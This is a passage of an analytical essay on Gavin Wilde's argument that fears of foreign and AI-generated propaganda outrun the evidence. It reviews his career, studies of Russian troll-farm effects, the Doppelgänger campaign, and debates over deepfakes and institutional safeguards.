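# Gavin Wilde's skepticism about AI disinformation alarmism

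## Gavin Wilde's career and the fear he argues against

Gavin Wilde is an American analyst of Russia, propaganda and cyber conflict, and a former director for Russia on the White House's National Security Council. He argues that people fear foreign propaganda much more than the evidence of its effects justifies, and that this fear may damage trust in democratic institutions as much as the propaganda does. He has the same doubts about AI-made propaganda, although only a small part of his writing is about AI.

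The dispute took its current form after the 2016 US presidential election. Russian military hackers stole emails from the Democratic Party and Hillary Clinton's campaign, and WikiLeaks published many of them. Staff at a Russian "troll farm" posed as ordinary Americans on social media to influence voters. When Donald Trump won an election that most observers had expected him to lose, officials, journalists and researchers asked how much Russia had influenced the result. After chatbots and image generators became publicly available, many of the same people began to ask what the next such campaign could do with those tools.

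### Career

Wilde used to work inside the agencies that raised the alarm. According to his CV on the *Gavin Wilde* page of the Latvian Institute of International Affairs (LIIA), a think tank in Riga, he took a degree in Russian studies in 2008 and was a senior analyst in the US Department of Defense from 2009 to 2021, managing a staff of more than 80. He worked in the department's National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. There he worked on the January 2017 assessment in which the US intelligence agencies blamed Vladimir Putin for interference in the 2016 election. Rolling Stone's *He Confirmed Russia Meddled in 2016 to Help Trump*, a profile of the CIA analyst Michael van Landingham, who wrote the first draft, describes Wilde as working with him on it. According to the notes to a podcast interview, Cyber Focus' *Responding Effectively to Foreign Propaganda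 with Gavin Wilde* (2024), he also worked on the corresponding assessment for 2020.

In 2018 and 2019, Wilde was a director on the National Security Council's staff, responsible for Russia, the Baltic states and the Caucasus. His job included coordinating the government's efforts against Russian influence, such as its work on election security. In 2022, he joined the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, and began teaching master's courses on information conflict at Johns Hopkins University.

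His current post is a little unclear. Carnegie still listed him as a nonresident fellow in May 2026, but by June the Carnegie Endowment's *Gavin Wilde* page listed him as a former one. The same page still lists him as teaching at Johns Hopkins and as a fellow at Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a restrained US foreign policy. LIIA's *Gavin Wilde* profile lists him as a senior researcher based in Riga, but it also still includes the Carnegie fellowship, so it may be out of date.

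Wilde helped write the document that blamed Russia, so he does not doubt that Russia was responsible. Van Landingham has since come to a similar view to Wilde's. He told Rolling Stone that he could not tell whether such campaigns had changed anybody's mind. The agreement of two insiders is suggestive, but it is weak evidence about the campaigns' effects, because their expertise was in what the Kremlin wanted and did, and American voters were outside their remit.

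### Terms

Following a standard textbook by Garth Jowett and Victoria O'Donnell, Wilde defines propaganda as a deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions and direct behaviour to suit the propagandist. Propaganda in this sense does not have to involve lying. Disinformation is a narrower term for false or misleading content that somebody spreads on purpose, while misinformation is false content regardless of intent.

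The emails that Russian hackers took in 2016 from John Podesta, the chairman of Clinton's campaign, were genuine. Van Landingham recalled having to search the leaks for forgeries because the campaign would not confirm that the emails were real. Leaking true documents to hurt a candidate is propaganda but not disinformation, so a finding about how readily people believe falsehoods does not settle what effect a well-timed leak can have.

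An influence operation is an organised, often covert effort by a state or its contractors to sway a foreign public, using true or false material. Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, audio or video on request. A deepfake is a synthetic image, video or audio clip, made with machine learning, that passes for a genuine recording.

### The case for alarm

The fear predates the 2016 vote. In *The Menace of Unreality*, Weiss and Pomerantsev warned that Kremlin military and intelligence thinkers had come to speak of information as a weapon, "a tool to confuse, blackmail, demoralize, subvert and paralyze", rather than in terms of persuasion or public diplomacy. On this view, Russia was exploiting freedom of speech to make honest debate impossible, and a democracy that responded with better arguments had misunderstood the attack.

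The election seemed to prove them right. In a January 2017 assessment, the CIA, the FBI and the NSA concluded that Putin had ordered an influence campaign, had clearly preferred Trump and had hoped to improve Trump's chances. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence that he had acted to help Trump. The NSA, Wilde's own agency, had only moderate confidence in that one judgement. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the assessment properly represented the intelligence the agencies had collected. The second Trump administration has tried to discredit the assessment. In May 2025 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered a review of the assessment's methods, which the agency published as *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025).

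That quarrel over Putin's motives and the analysts' procedures has little bearing on Wilde's argument, which depends on a passage that drew less attention. In a note on the scope of their work, the agencies wrote that they had not assessed the Russian campaign's effect on the outcome of the election, because their job is to study foreign actors and they do not analyse American public opinion. The national security blog emptywheel's *The Declassified Russian Hack Report* (2017) quoted the note and called it "a bit of a cop-out". That complaint is fair from a reader who wanted to know whether Russia had swung the election. But the note also means that the report on which the alarm was founded established Russia's intent and methods without assessing their effect.

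In February 2018 the European Political Strategy Centre, the European Commission's in-house think tank, held a hearing that it published as *Preserving Democracy in the Digital Age* (2018). The organisers warned that elections "might be manipulated or swung", and that by the time anyone exposes a false story, it has already damaged "the very concepts of truth, fact and reality". The second warning is harder to rebut. A sceptic can answer the first by showing that few votes changed, but a campaign that changed no votes could still teach people to trust nothing.

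Governments acted on both. In *From Panic to Policy* (2024), his main essay on whether propaganda works, Wilde recounts that by 2020 the United States was using military, police, diplomatic, intelligence and economic tools to defend public confidence in elections. US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, reportedly disrupted the troll farm before the 2018 midterms, and The Soufan Center's *Growing Concern Over Foreign Interference in 2020 U.S. Presidential Election* (2020) says it was working against Russian operations again two years later. In July 2020 William Evanina, the government's counterintelligence chief, told the public that Russia was still spreading disinformation in order "to weaken the United States and diminish our global role" (The Washington Times, 2020). *Democratic Offense Against Disinformation*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), credited democracies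 with an emerging system of defence that included a growing network of researchers who detect campaigns, and urged the incoming US administration to lead democracies onto the offensive.

### What generative AI added to it

Generative AI gave people a new reason for the fear. Josh Goldstein, Girish Sastry and colleagues from Georgetown University, OpenAI and Stanford described it in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* in January 2023. A troll farm has to pay people who can write convincingly in a foreign language. A language model does much of that work for very little money, so existing propagandists can produce more and newcomers can afford to start.

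The model can also tailor its wording to a particular audience or hold one-on-one conversations. Its posts are harder to detect because it can word each one differently. Troll farms tend to paste the same text into many accounts, which helps investigators link those accounts. Goldstein and colleagues were forecasting what propagandists might do and had not measured any change in what audiences believed.

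The worry about tailored messages added to an older one about personal data. Companies in the United States collect and sell detailed records of people's lives under few rules. Since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a British consultancy harvested the data of millions of Facebook users for political campaigns, many had feared that such records would let propagandists identify susceptible people. A model that could write a different message for each profile seemed to give propagandists the ability they lacked. In January 2024, with elections due that year in the United States, India and much of Europe, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. The ranking came from a survey of experts, so it is good evidence of how widely the fear had spread, but not of what disinformation actually does.

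The alarm has outlasted those elections, and its supporters can now point to much more synthetic material than they could in 2024. The Cipher Brief's *The Last Undefended Perimeter*, an opinion piece, counts more than 110 synthetic videos that Iran aimed at Western audiences in the spring of 2026. It also makes the economic argument that attackers spend almost nothing, while the people who must sort true from false face a continuous expense. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Information Disorder and Irregular Warfare* describes fabricated footage from the same war, including footage of an American aircraft carrier sinking, which had not happened. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has also signed a cable telling the State Department to actively combat adversaries' information warfare, according to *Information warfare*, a page of commentary from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies.

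### How Wilde came to his position

Wilde became sceptical about the effects of disinformation only later, but his early work already showed some caution. Wilde (2018), in *The Kremlin Subverts Media Abroad to Cement the Narrative at Home*, treated Russian disinformation as a threat and read it as the work of an insecure regime. Putin had taken control of Russian television and newspapers in his first years in power, and the remaining threat to his version of events came from abroad, so he set out to subvert foreign media too. Wilde warned Washington against "Red Scare" impulses and against emboldening Moscow by amplifying the effects it wanted.

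Wilde's August 2020 essay for the legal and security site Lawfare, *The Intelligence Community's Role in Countering Malign Foreign Influence on Social Media*, opens with a mistake Twitter made in 2017. The company searched for accounts belonging to the Russian troll farm and reported the results to Congress. Researchers at Clemson University later found that several of the accounts seemed to belong to real Americans who had no idea they were under suspicion. Wilde took this as a warning to the intelligence agencies, for whom such an error would be much worse.

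He thought they had "rightfully marshaled forces", but asked how they could act without watching the political speech of their own citizens. He proposed two tests beyond legality. One was legitimacy, meaning whether the agencies could explain to the public how they told foreign-orchestrated posts from protected American speech. The other was efficacy, which was in doubt because analysts already had more data than they could process and nobody had shown that automated tools would find the relevant posts.

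Three principles followed. First, the agencies should concentrate on foreign actors, because only they have the legal authority and the means to discover a foreign government's intentions. Second, they should look for technical methods and ignore content. Russian operatives had largely stopped inventing stories and were amplifying existing quarrels among Americans, so treating a hashtag or a political theme as a sign of foreign control would also implicate Americans who sincerely shared it. Third, they should pass what they learned about methods to companies, universities and civil society, which were better placed to judge content and discuss it with the public.

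This put Wilde slightly at odds with Jon Bateman, later a colleague at Carnegie. A month earlier, Bateman (2020) had argued in *American Voters Deserve Facts on Outside Influence on this Election* that voters should demand actionable intelligence about foreign influence, since the public was its own main defence. In his 2020 essay, Wilde mentioned AI only as something the agencies might use, and he suggested a standing committee to vet such tools for risks to civil liberties.

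In 2020 Wilde wrote that Russia's attacks on two election cycles had shown that protecting the machinery of voting was half the battle, and that securing public confidence was the other half. He assumed that foreign posts could endanger that confidence. By 2024 he was questioning that assumption, and in *From Panic to Policy* he finds no consensus among researchers that foreign posts have this effect. So he now lists the official warnings of autumn 2020 among the measures that risked giving Russian operatives free publicity in the United States and undeserved credit in Moscow, and suggests that it may be right to deliberately ignore more online propaganda. In both essays he distrusts government as a referee of speech.

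Wilde discusses AI in only one sentence of the 2024 essay. He accepts that AI threatens to bring a flood of deepfakes, but says that hypervigilance is likely to fail and to use up attention better spent elsewhere. He covers the subject more fully in a separate essay on deepfakes, *Pyrite or Panic?*

### What he grants

Wilde concedes there is no doubt that Russian and Chinese intelligence services covertly try to sway Americans, and he regards the methods of online propagandists as well documented. His position doesn't require him to play down the evidence that has appeared since. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026), an investigation for the Russian exile outlet The Insider, traces a network that publishes fake stories under the names of real foreign news organisations, and identifies Foreign Ministry officials and Security Council staff among the people behind it.

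He also thinks it reasonable for states to be wary. In his account, governments perceive information threats to the security of their networks, their ability to avoid surprise, and the public's sense of well-being. He writes that Moscow breached all three in 2016, the last perhaps most jarringly. He takes the trade in personal data seriously too. "Data-Broke", an essay listed on American Affairs' *Gavin Wilde* page, treats the mass of consumer data that adversaries may already hold as an urgent counterintelligence problem. A foreign intelligence service can use such data to find and study people, whether or not it can also use it to persuade them.

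Wilde disagrees with alarmists about what online propaganda causes. He compares the situation with the Cold War, when Americans knew exactly what a nuclear weapon would do but were unsure what the Soviet Union had or intended. With online propaganda, the intentions and methods are known, but the effects are uncertain.

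## Does foreign propaganda change minds?

In *From Panic to Policy*, published in the Texas National Security Review in 2024, Wilde argues that nobody has shown that foreign propaganda reliably changes minds, and that governments should take this seriously instead of assuming that proof will come. He rejects the idea of direct effects, in which a message changes its audience's beliefs or behaviour in a uniform, predictable way, but he doesn't argue that propaganda never has any effect.

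### The argument

Wilde begins by noting that studies of online media have not established a uniform causal link between what people see and major changes in what they believe or do. Scholars also disagree about methods. Wilde takes no side, but argues that if researchers who study media cannot work out how it affects people, foreign intelligence services probably cannot either, and a propagandist who doesn't know what a message will do cannot steer anyone with it. He points to the US military, which spent hundreds of millions of dollars on information operations in Afghanistan and elsewhere with mixed success.

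He then gives reasons to think audiences are hard to persuade. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people ignore most attempts to sway them, whether by advertisers, politicians or propagandists, and that failing to accept truths does them more harm than accepting lies. The philosopher Dan Williams describes a "marketplace of rationalizations", in which people want to hold certain beliefs and others compete to justify those beliefs for money, attention and status. Felix Simon and Chico Camargo, who study misinformation, suggest that people are more discerning than most accounts of "fake news" imply. On this view, a false story mostly reaches people who already believed something similar or were willing to.

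Propaganda makes few converts, but it can still influence people who are inclined to believe it. A forged document may make someone who would like to believe that Ukraine's leaders are thieves surer of the belief, or more willing to repeat it in public. Wilde takes the demand for such material as a reason to look for its domestic causes. This is sensible, but a foreign supplier who meets the demand still has some influence.

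### A recurring fear

Wilde thinks Americans have had this debate before. In the 1920s the journalist Walter Lippmann, who had helped rally the public behind the First World War, concluded that ordinary citizens could not master complicated public questions. He and several contemporaries assumed that the media influenced people directly and powerfully. Edward Bernays, a pioneer of public relations, inferred that the government had a duty to lead the public towards the right views. Harold Lasswell, a theorist of communication, wanted officials to protect democracy by systematically manipulating their own citizens. The philosopher John Dewey, Lippmann's main opponent, held that people acquire knowledge by dealing with one another, and that under the right conditions they could govern themselves without such management.

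Later scholars mocked the early theory as the "hypodermic needle" or "magic bullet" model. The sociologist Joseph Klapper argued that media mostly reinforce what people already think. As television spread, researchers gradually stopped trying to prove direct effects and studied subtler ones, such as agenda-setting, in which news coverage influences which issues people consider important. Politicians were slower to abandon the early theory. In the 1950s Senator Joseph McCarthy and his allies still feared that communists could undermine American democracy from within, and the media were a frequent target.

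The internet then revived the old theory. If companies could record what millions of people read, clicked and shared, perhaps someone could predict their opinions and change them. Wilde objects that somebody has to choose what counts as data, and that large databases contain many meaningless correlations. He adds that researchers have no population untouched by media to use as a control group, and that even advertisers, who have more of this data than anyone, have not settled how well online advertising sells things. He compares the method to working out a film's plot by staring into the projector. In a podcast interview with Hendrix (2024), published as *Don't Hype Disinfo, Say Disinfo Experts*, he called the problem a "streetlight effect" because researchers search where the data are, while a person's income, religion and chats with the barber go unrecorded.

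This history is a good reason for caution about the next alarming claim, but it can't show that the present fear is wrong. It also complicates Wilde's skepticism, because scholars replaced the theory of direct effects with theories of indirect ones, such as the power to decide what a country argues about, and that power is considerable.

### Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016

The best single piece of evidence for Wilde's view comes from *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023). The Internet Research Agency is the troll farm's formal name. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users three times, first in April 2016 and last just before the election, and afterwards asked how they had voted. The researchers collected about 1.2 billion posts, covering eight months, from every account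 these people followed, and searched for those from accounts that Twitter had linked to foreign governments.

Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the troll farm's posts, but 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% for nearly all of them. In the last month of the election campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. Self-described strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did, so the posts mostly reached people who were already likely to vote for Trump.

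The researchers then compared each person's answers before and after, and found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in opinion on eight policy issues, in how far apart people thought the candidates were, or in voting. The estimated shifts in issue positions were close to zero, at around 0.05 standard deviations. For all but one of 18 outcomes, the researchers could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations.

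For votes, the study's central estimate was a fall of 0.18 percentage points in support for Trump, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. The top of that range is slightly larger than Trump's margin in Wisconsin, 0.77 points, and his margins in Michigan and Pennsylvania were smaller still. But the estimate applies only to Twitter users, who were about a fifth of American adults. Across the whole electorate, even a 0.78-point rise among those users would be a shift of under 0.2 points, and Clinton needed to win several states to change the result.

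This null result has several limits. Eady and colleagues knew which posts appeared in people's feeds, but not which ones people read. Their comparison was not a randomized experiment. One per cent of the sample is about 15 people, and the estimates depend heavily on the few who were most exposed, nearly all of them partisans. Most importantly, the study covers posts on only one platform, so it has no bearing on Facebook or the hacked emails. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins, told Hendrix that the emails were the more important part of the operation. They reached voters through newspapers and television, and a study that counts troll posts would classify the resulting stories as domestic news.

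Wilde also cites experiments that academics ran with Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 election. Significant changes to users' experience of the platforms did not significantly alter their attitudes or how polarised they were. The researchers controlled what changed, which makes this stronger evidence about cause. But they were testing the design of the platforms over one election season, not the effect of a hostile campaign, so the results are weaker evidence about propaganda.

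### Effects that nobody can aim

Wilde's argument is weakest where it draws conclusions about adversaries from what researchers know. A propagandist needs to know roughly what a message will do to steer an audience, but needs to know much less to disrupt one, and messages with unpredictable effects can still do harm. Russia's ignorance of those effects is a serious handicap if it wants Americans to vote for a particular candidate, but if it would settle for Americans trusting each other less, it can try many things and see what happens.

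Wilde partly concedes this. He writes that whatever effects foreign propaganda has are more likely to be "indirect and emergent", mixed with other social and political developments, than to be changes that would not otherwise have happened. He compares the problem to natural systems that are so sensitive to their starting conditions that the search for single causes is fruitless. In such systems, most small disturbances do nothing, but an occasional one has a large effect. That is an excellent reason to disbelieve anyone who claims to have swung an election by design, but it doesn't justify confidence that their propaganda was harmless.

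The political scientist Dov Levin compared historical cases of great powers meddling in foreign elections, and Wilde accepts in his footnotes that such meddling may have a statistically significant effect on results. But Levin counts campaign money, threats and promises as meddling, along with covert smears, so it is hard to say how much of any effect is due to propaganda. Wilde also notes that success seems to depend on doubts the public already has about its institutions and leaders.

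Wilde's point about the burden of proof still stands. He warns against assuming that online propaganda works and that researchers have merely failed to detect its effects. No result could count against that assumption, and a government that held it could not tell whether its countermeasures had achieved anything.

### When the warning does the damage

The assumption may also do harm. In May 2024 Wilde, Rid, Olga Belogolova and Lee Foster published "Don't Hype the Disinformation Threat" in Foreign Affairs. Belogolova had led policy on influence operations at Meta, and Foster had analysed them for the security company Mandiant. All four warned against both playing down and exaggerating foreign campaigns. Exaggeration, they argued, draws new attention to falsehoods and persuades people that their opponents are controlled by foreign powers. One of their examples was Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker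 of the House, who had called demands for a ceasefire in Gaza Putin's message and said, without offering evidence, that she thought some of the protesters had links to Russia.

The operators seem to understand this. Belogolova told Hendrix that just before the 2018 midterm elections, the troll farm put up a website that investigators could easily trace to it, telling Americans they were powerless to stop the troll farm. Eady and colleagues similarly conclude their paper by suggesting that the 2016 campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. Experts have long feared that propaganda will make citizens lose faith in their institutions, but Wilde worries that careless warnings about it can lead the people who run those institutions to distrust the public.

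*Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2024) tested whether alarm has such harmful effects. In May 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 1,790 Americans to three groups. The first read an article, written to look like journalism, that stressed the dangers of disinformation. The second read a version that cited the same studies but added others showing that disinformation had limited reach and effects. The third read nothing. All three groups then answered questions on seven-point scales.

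The alarming article raised people's sense of threat by only 0.17 points, but the group that read nothing already averaged 5.6 out of 7, so there was little room to rise. The balanced article lowered the sense of threat by 0.81 points. The alarming article also reduced satisfaction with American democracy by 0.19 points and increased support for restricting online speech by the same amount, while the balanced one did neither. Neither article affected people's willingness to accept election results or their support for democracy as a system.

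This supports Wilde, but the evidence is weak. Both harmful effects only just reached statistical significance, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch say that the result on satisfaction needs further testing. They expect the effects to build up with repeated warnings, which is plausible, but they did not test it. In *Too Much Alarmism?*, Eberl, Heřmanová and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 2,300 people each in Austria and the Czech Republic. In their preliminary results, alarming messages had no significant effect on satisfaction with democracy. The messages did increase polarisation compared with calmer ones, so alarm may still do a different kind of harm.

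This evidence is also in tension with the rest of Wilde's case. A drop of 0.19 points is about a tenth of a standard deviation, and Russian posts could have had an effect of that size without exceeding the limit that Eady and colleagues reported. And if a single short article about disinformation can make people less satisfied with democracy, then media messages do shift opinion, at least for a few minutes. Wilde can reply that American politicians and news organisations reach far more people than Russian trolls do, as the Twitter figures confirm. That is a fair answer, but his claim would then be about who is speaking and how many people they reach, and no longer about how hard people are to influence.

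### Doppelgänger

Doppelgänger, the Russian campaign that imitates real news organisations, is a useful test because hackers have exposed its internal files. A Moscow contractor, the Social Design Agency, has run it for Putin's Presidential Administration since 2022. *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (2025), from Lund University's Psychological Defence Research Institute, describes the campaign's aims as weakening support for Ukraine, promoting Russian narratives and sowing mistrust in Western democracies.

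In September 2024 the US Justice Department released a large set of material about the campaign, and a few weeks later the Süddeutsche Zeitung reported receiving hacked documents from inside the campaign (Jurecic, Rid and Patja 2024). Rid studied the documents and wrote about them in "The Lies Russia Tells Itself", published in Foreign Affairs. In spring 2024 he had said that contractors exaggerate their results to win promotions and funding, and had joked that it was unclear whether firms around Moscow or firms around Washington made more money from this.

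In October 2026, Lyndell described more hacked correspondence that fits that description. The agency's people called themselves "ideological troops" and "social architects". They kept a folder of publications about their own work to show their client, the Presidential Administration. It included Western articles debunking their stories alongside posts by people who had fallen for them. Lyndell concludes that the team has had more failures than successes.

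Most measurements of the campaign's reach count its output. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), a report by a company that tracks such campaigns, covers a wave of posts on X in October 2026, shortly before the US midterms. More than 50 fake personas posted, and over 1,000 other fake accounts pushed their posts into popular conversations an estimated 150,000 times. Alethea found that the posts drew little authentic engagement, and this finding carries some weight because the company has no commercial reason to play the threat down. DomainTools, another security company, estimates that Doppelgänger's campaigns could reach 3 to 5 million users, which does not show how many they did reach. It adds that the aim may be to make certain narratives familiar by repetition, more than to persuade anyone directly. If so, a lack of likes and replies would not prove failure, though nobody has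 yet shown that the repetition works.

Those running the campaign were proudest of a story that associates of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. It appeared in a Russian newspaper in late 2023, with supposed documents from a yacht brokers' association. Within weeks the Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene had shared it and JD Vance, then a senator, had alluded to it on a podcast. Lyndell treats this as a Doppelgänger success. "Don't Hype the Disinformation Threat" had already used the same story to argue the opposite, because Vance had joked about Zelensky's yachts in July 2023, months before the Russian version appeared. Rid told Hendrix that a two-minute search on X had turned up earlier examples of the rumour.

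Even on the Russian side, it is unclear who deserves credit for the story. The English version ran on a site founded by John Mark Dougan, an American living in Russia. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation “Storm-1516”* (Hock, 2026) identifies Dougan as the architect of Storm-1516, a separate operation funded by a different Russian organisation. So the Social Design Agency may have been taking credit for another operation's work, which was itself a copy of an American rumour. Still, Wilde and his co-authors prove a little less than they suggest. Forged documents can turn a vague rumour into something a politician feels able to cite, and here politicians did cite it. But nobody has shown that it turned anyone against Ukraine who was not already hostile, and Congress approved a large aid package the following spring.

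Russia also works through people who already have an audience. Cristo (2026) reports in *Revealed* that a hack of the Russian site RRN exposed interviews with more than 500 people from over 50 countries, including legislators and former senior officers from NATO states. Many of them already regarded Russia as a misunderstood partner and would have said much the same without the Kremlin's help, though perhaps to fewer people.

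### Where researchers disagree

Wilde is a sceptic, like Mercier, Williams and Simon, and his views are close to those of the psychologist Sacha Altay. In *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible* (2023), Altay and Acerbi surveyed people in Britain and the United States and traced their worry about misinformation to a low opinion of other people's judgement. Wilde finds the same pessimism about the public in Lippmann.

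Other researchers think the sceptics have gone too far. Zarine Kharazian and colleagues at the University of Washington replied in January 2024 that some critics misrepresent the field they attack. Wilde himself cites their reply as evidence that there is no consensus. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues argued in Nature the same year that misinformation is a bigger threat to democracy than people might think. The charge of misrepresentation is partly fair to anyone who spends much time refuting the theory of direct effects, since by Wilde's own account scholars abandoned it decades ago. His argument works much better against politicians, who did not abandon it.

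Much of the dispute is about what to count as harm. Sceptics who find no changed votes say that a campaign failed, while people who worry about trust, or about what politicians feel free to repeat, say that the sceptics measured the wrong thing. Averages can also hide effects on small groups. An average effect of zero across 1,496 people is compatible with a strong effect on three of them, and although three people cannot swing an election, they can commit a violent act. Wilde's evidence is mostly about averages, so it is much better at ruling out mass persuasion than harm done by a few people.

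Jungherr and Rauchfleisch exclude countries at war, such as Ukraine, and targets of long foreign campaigns, such as Taiwan, where they expect disinformation to be more dangerous. Wilde is more inclined to apply his view widely. When Hendrix asked him whether the world was taking disinformation too lightly anywhere, Wilde recalled journalists who had grown up with only state media, and said that outsiders underestimate how well people in such countries can tell when someone is lying to them. That may be true, but his evidence is an anecdote about people who became investigative journalists.

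Recent reviews have moved closer to the sceptics' position but do not fully adopt it. Martini and Brodersen describe a December 2024 review of more than 1,500 publications that found no robust evidence that disinformation erodes democracy, especially in the richer countries of the global North. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) describes how research moved from the view that disinformation has powerful effects to the view that its effects are limited, and then to a third view, that particular kinds of false information do harm in particular circumstances. CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence and interference*, a British project that is trying to identify those circumstances, notes that Russia runs several operations at once, with different methods and targets. Wilde's talk of indirect and emergent effects is compatible with the third view,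 but he has not said which circumstances would worry him.

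## Do deepfakes and generative AI change the answer?

*From Panic to Policy* relies on studies of media that people made. Wilde mentions AI in only one sentence of the article, where he warns against hypervigilance. The footnote cites a 2023 forecast by Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues and an essay on misinformation that Michael Caulfield published in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. So Wilde's warning was a judgement about priorities, made in March 2024 with little evidence about AI's effects.

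His general argument has a consequence for AI, although he doesn't spell it out there. If propagandists fail because they don't know what a message will do to people, a machine that writes messages cheaply doesn't help them much. He also warns against judging the results of manipulation by the number of attempts, which generative AI increases. This reasoning would fail if AI models turned out to be much more persuasive than people, or if they could find propagandists an audience. It also doesn't address the fear that fakes will make people doubt genuine recordings. Wilde took up deepfakes a year later.

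### "Pyrite or Panic?"

The title of Wilde's 2025 essay, *Pyrite or Panic?*, refers to fool's gold and raises the question of whether the fakes or the alarm about them should worry us more. Wilde (2025) accepts that machine learning has made fake audio and video easier to produce and harder to tell from genuine recordings. But he argues that organisations and their rules can protect people against fakes better than detection software can. He calls such a safeguard an institutional backstop. Courts, newsrooms and election authorities are natural candidates.

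He discussed the essay that September on a Lawfare podcast, Sherman, Wilde and Patja (2025), *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde*. The conversation covered the long history of audiovisual fakery, the political climate around 2015 in which modern deepfakes developed, what deepfakes did or failed to do in the 2024 elections, and how law and policy could respond in a way that depends less on technology.

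History partly supports Wilde's skepticism. In the 1860s William Mumler sold Bostonians portraits that appeared to show the ghosts of their dead relatives behind them, and Stalin's retouchers later removed purged officials from photographs. Newspapers and courts kept using photographs anyway. But forgers today can work without the darkroom and considerable skill that Mumler needed.

The case against relying on detection is stronger. If fakes keep getting harder to tell from genuine recordings, detectors have to improve just as fast. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025), a Carnegie paper that Wilde contributed to but did not co-author, describes the other technical options. Developers can add a watermark to their model's output, but people can fake, remove or ignore watermarks. Camera makers can attach a cryptographic record showing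 where a genuine recording came from, but nobody can make the users of open-source AI tools take part.

Even a perfect detector would need someone the public trusted to report its results. Tech Policy Press' *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever* makes this point about certificates of authenticity, which are useless to people who distrust the certifier, and warns that the institutions that could do the certifying are eroding. Distrust is the most serious difficulty for Wilde's proposed institutional backstop, because the people most likely to accept a hostile fake are often those who don't trust the institution.

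### What recordings are for

The best philosophical case for alarm is about testimony, and only indirectly about video. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that our reasonable trust in what other people tell us depends, to a surprising extent, on the possibility that somebody recorded the events. She calls this role of recordings an epistemic backstop. A politician thinking of lying about what he said at a private dinner has to worry that a guest recorded him. That worry restrains him even if no recording exists, and a recording that does exist can settle the argument.

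Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* explains why this matters to Rini. A video can serve as an independent check on testimony because viewers feel that they are seeing the event for themselves. Once convincing fakes are common, viewers have to rely on the word of whoever filmed it, so the video no longer provides that check. The politician at the dinner can then say that the recording is fake.

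Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, replies that Rini mistakes the source of our trust in recordings. He argues that recordings are useful because social norms govern how people make and use them, so they were never as independent of human honesty as Rini supposes. Photographers could always manipulate pictures, and often did. On this view, deepfakes strain those norms, but people can repair them by the usual means, such as holding fakers responsible. He also complains that the search for technical solutions has distracted from the social side of the problem.

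Wilde's position is very close to this, and his phrase "institutional backstop" looks like an answer to Rini's. But his abstract names neither philosopher, so the resemblance may come partly from a shared literature. He could accept Rini's claim that testimony needs something to back it up and still deny that the backing has to be a recording.

I think Habgood-Coote is right about how we came to trust recordings. But norms restrain people who have a reputation to lose, and a foreign operator with a thousand disposable accounts has none. We then have to rely on whoever decides whether to pass a recording on, which is a reason to care about institutions, as Wilde does.

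Both camps can find some support in an incident from August 2024, when Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to fake a photograph of a crowd greeting her plane. The crowd was real, as Atlantic Council (2024) recounts. Thousands of people had been there and journalists had taken their own pictures, so anyone could check the claim without a deepfake detector. But the photograph alone did not end the argument, as Rini would expect. Researchers call the advantage a liar gains from such doubt the "liar's dividend". Wilde's worry about alarm also applies here, because months of warnings that AI fakes were about to flood the election may have made the false accusation easier to believe.

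### Institutions under pressure

Courts are the most promising example of an institutional backstop. In *Deepest Fakes*, Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) use the law of evidence to assess the threat because it is the area of law most directly concerned with truth. In an American court, the side that offers a recording must give grounds for thinking it is what they say it is, often through a witness whom the other side can question and who risks prosecution for lying. These checks take too long to help voters who see a recording on their phones the night before an election.

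News organisations have less time than courts, and they sometimes fail. During the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative article, Indian television channels repeated false online claims and reported that Indian forces had entered Pakistan. The channels should have stopped these rumours. Some viewers tried to check the news with AI models, which often invented events. A defender of Wilde can answer that the channels needed better editors, and that a deepfake detector would not have caught a false sentence. That's true, but anyone who relies on institutions to stop disinformation still has to say which ones will work in a crisis.

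Ball (2026), in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*, reports that Britain's Electoral Commission is building a tool to tell candidates about significant deepfakes of them soon after someone posts one. The commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, had in mind a video from Ireland's 2025 presidential election, which showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she had withdrawn and that the vote was off. He said that a similar video in Britain would "move a significant amount of votes". Connolly won by a wide margin, so her case doesn't show that such a video can swing a vote, or what would happen in a close race. The planned system uses detection software but leaves the denial to the candidate, whom voters have some reason to believe. It mixes digital and institutional safeguards, so Wilde's contrast between the two is too sharp for a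 scheme like this.

### The elections of 2024

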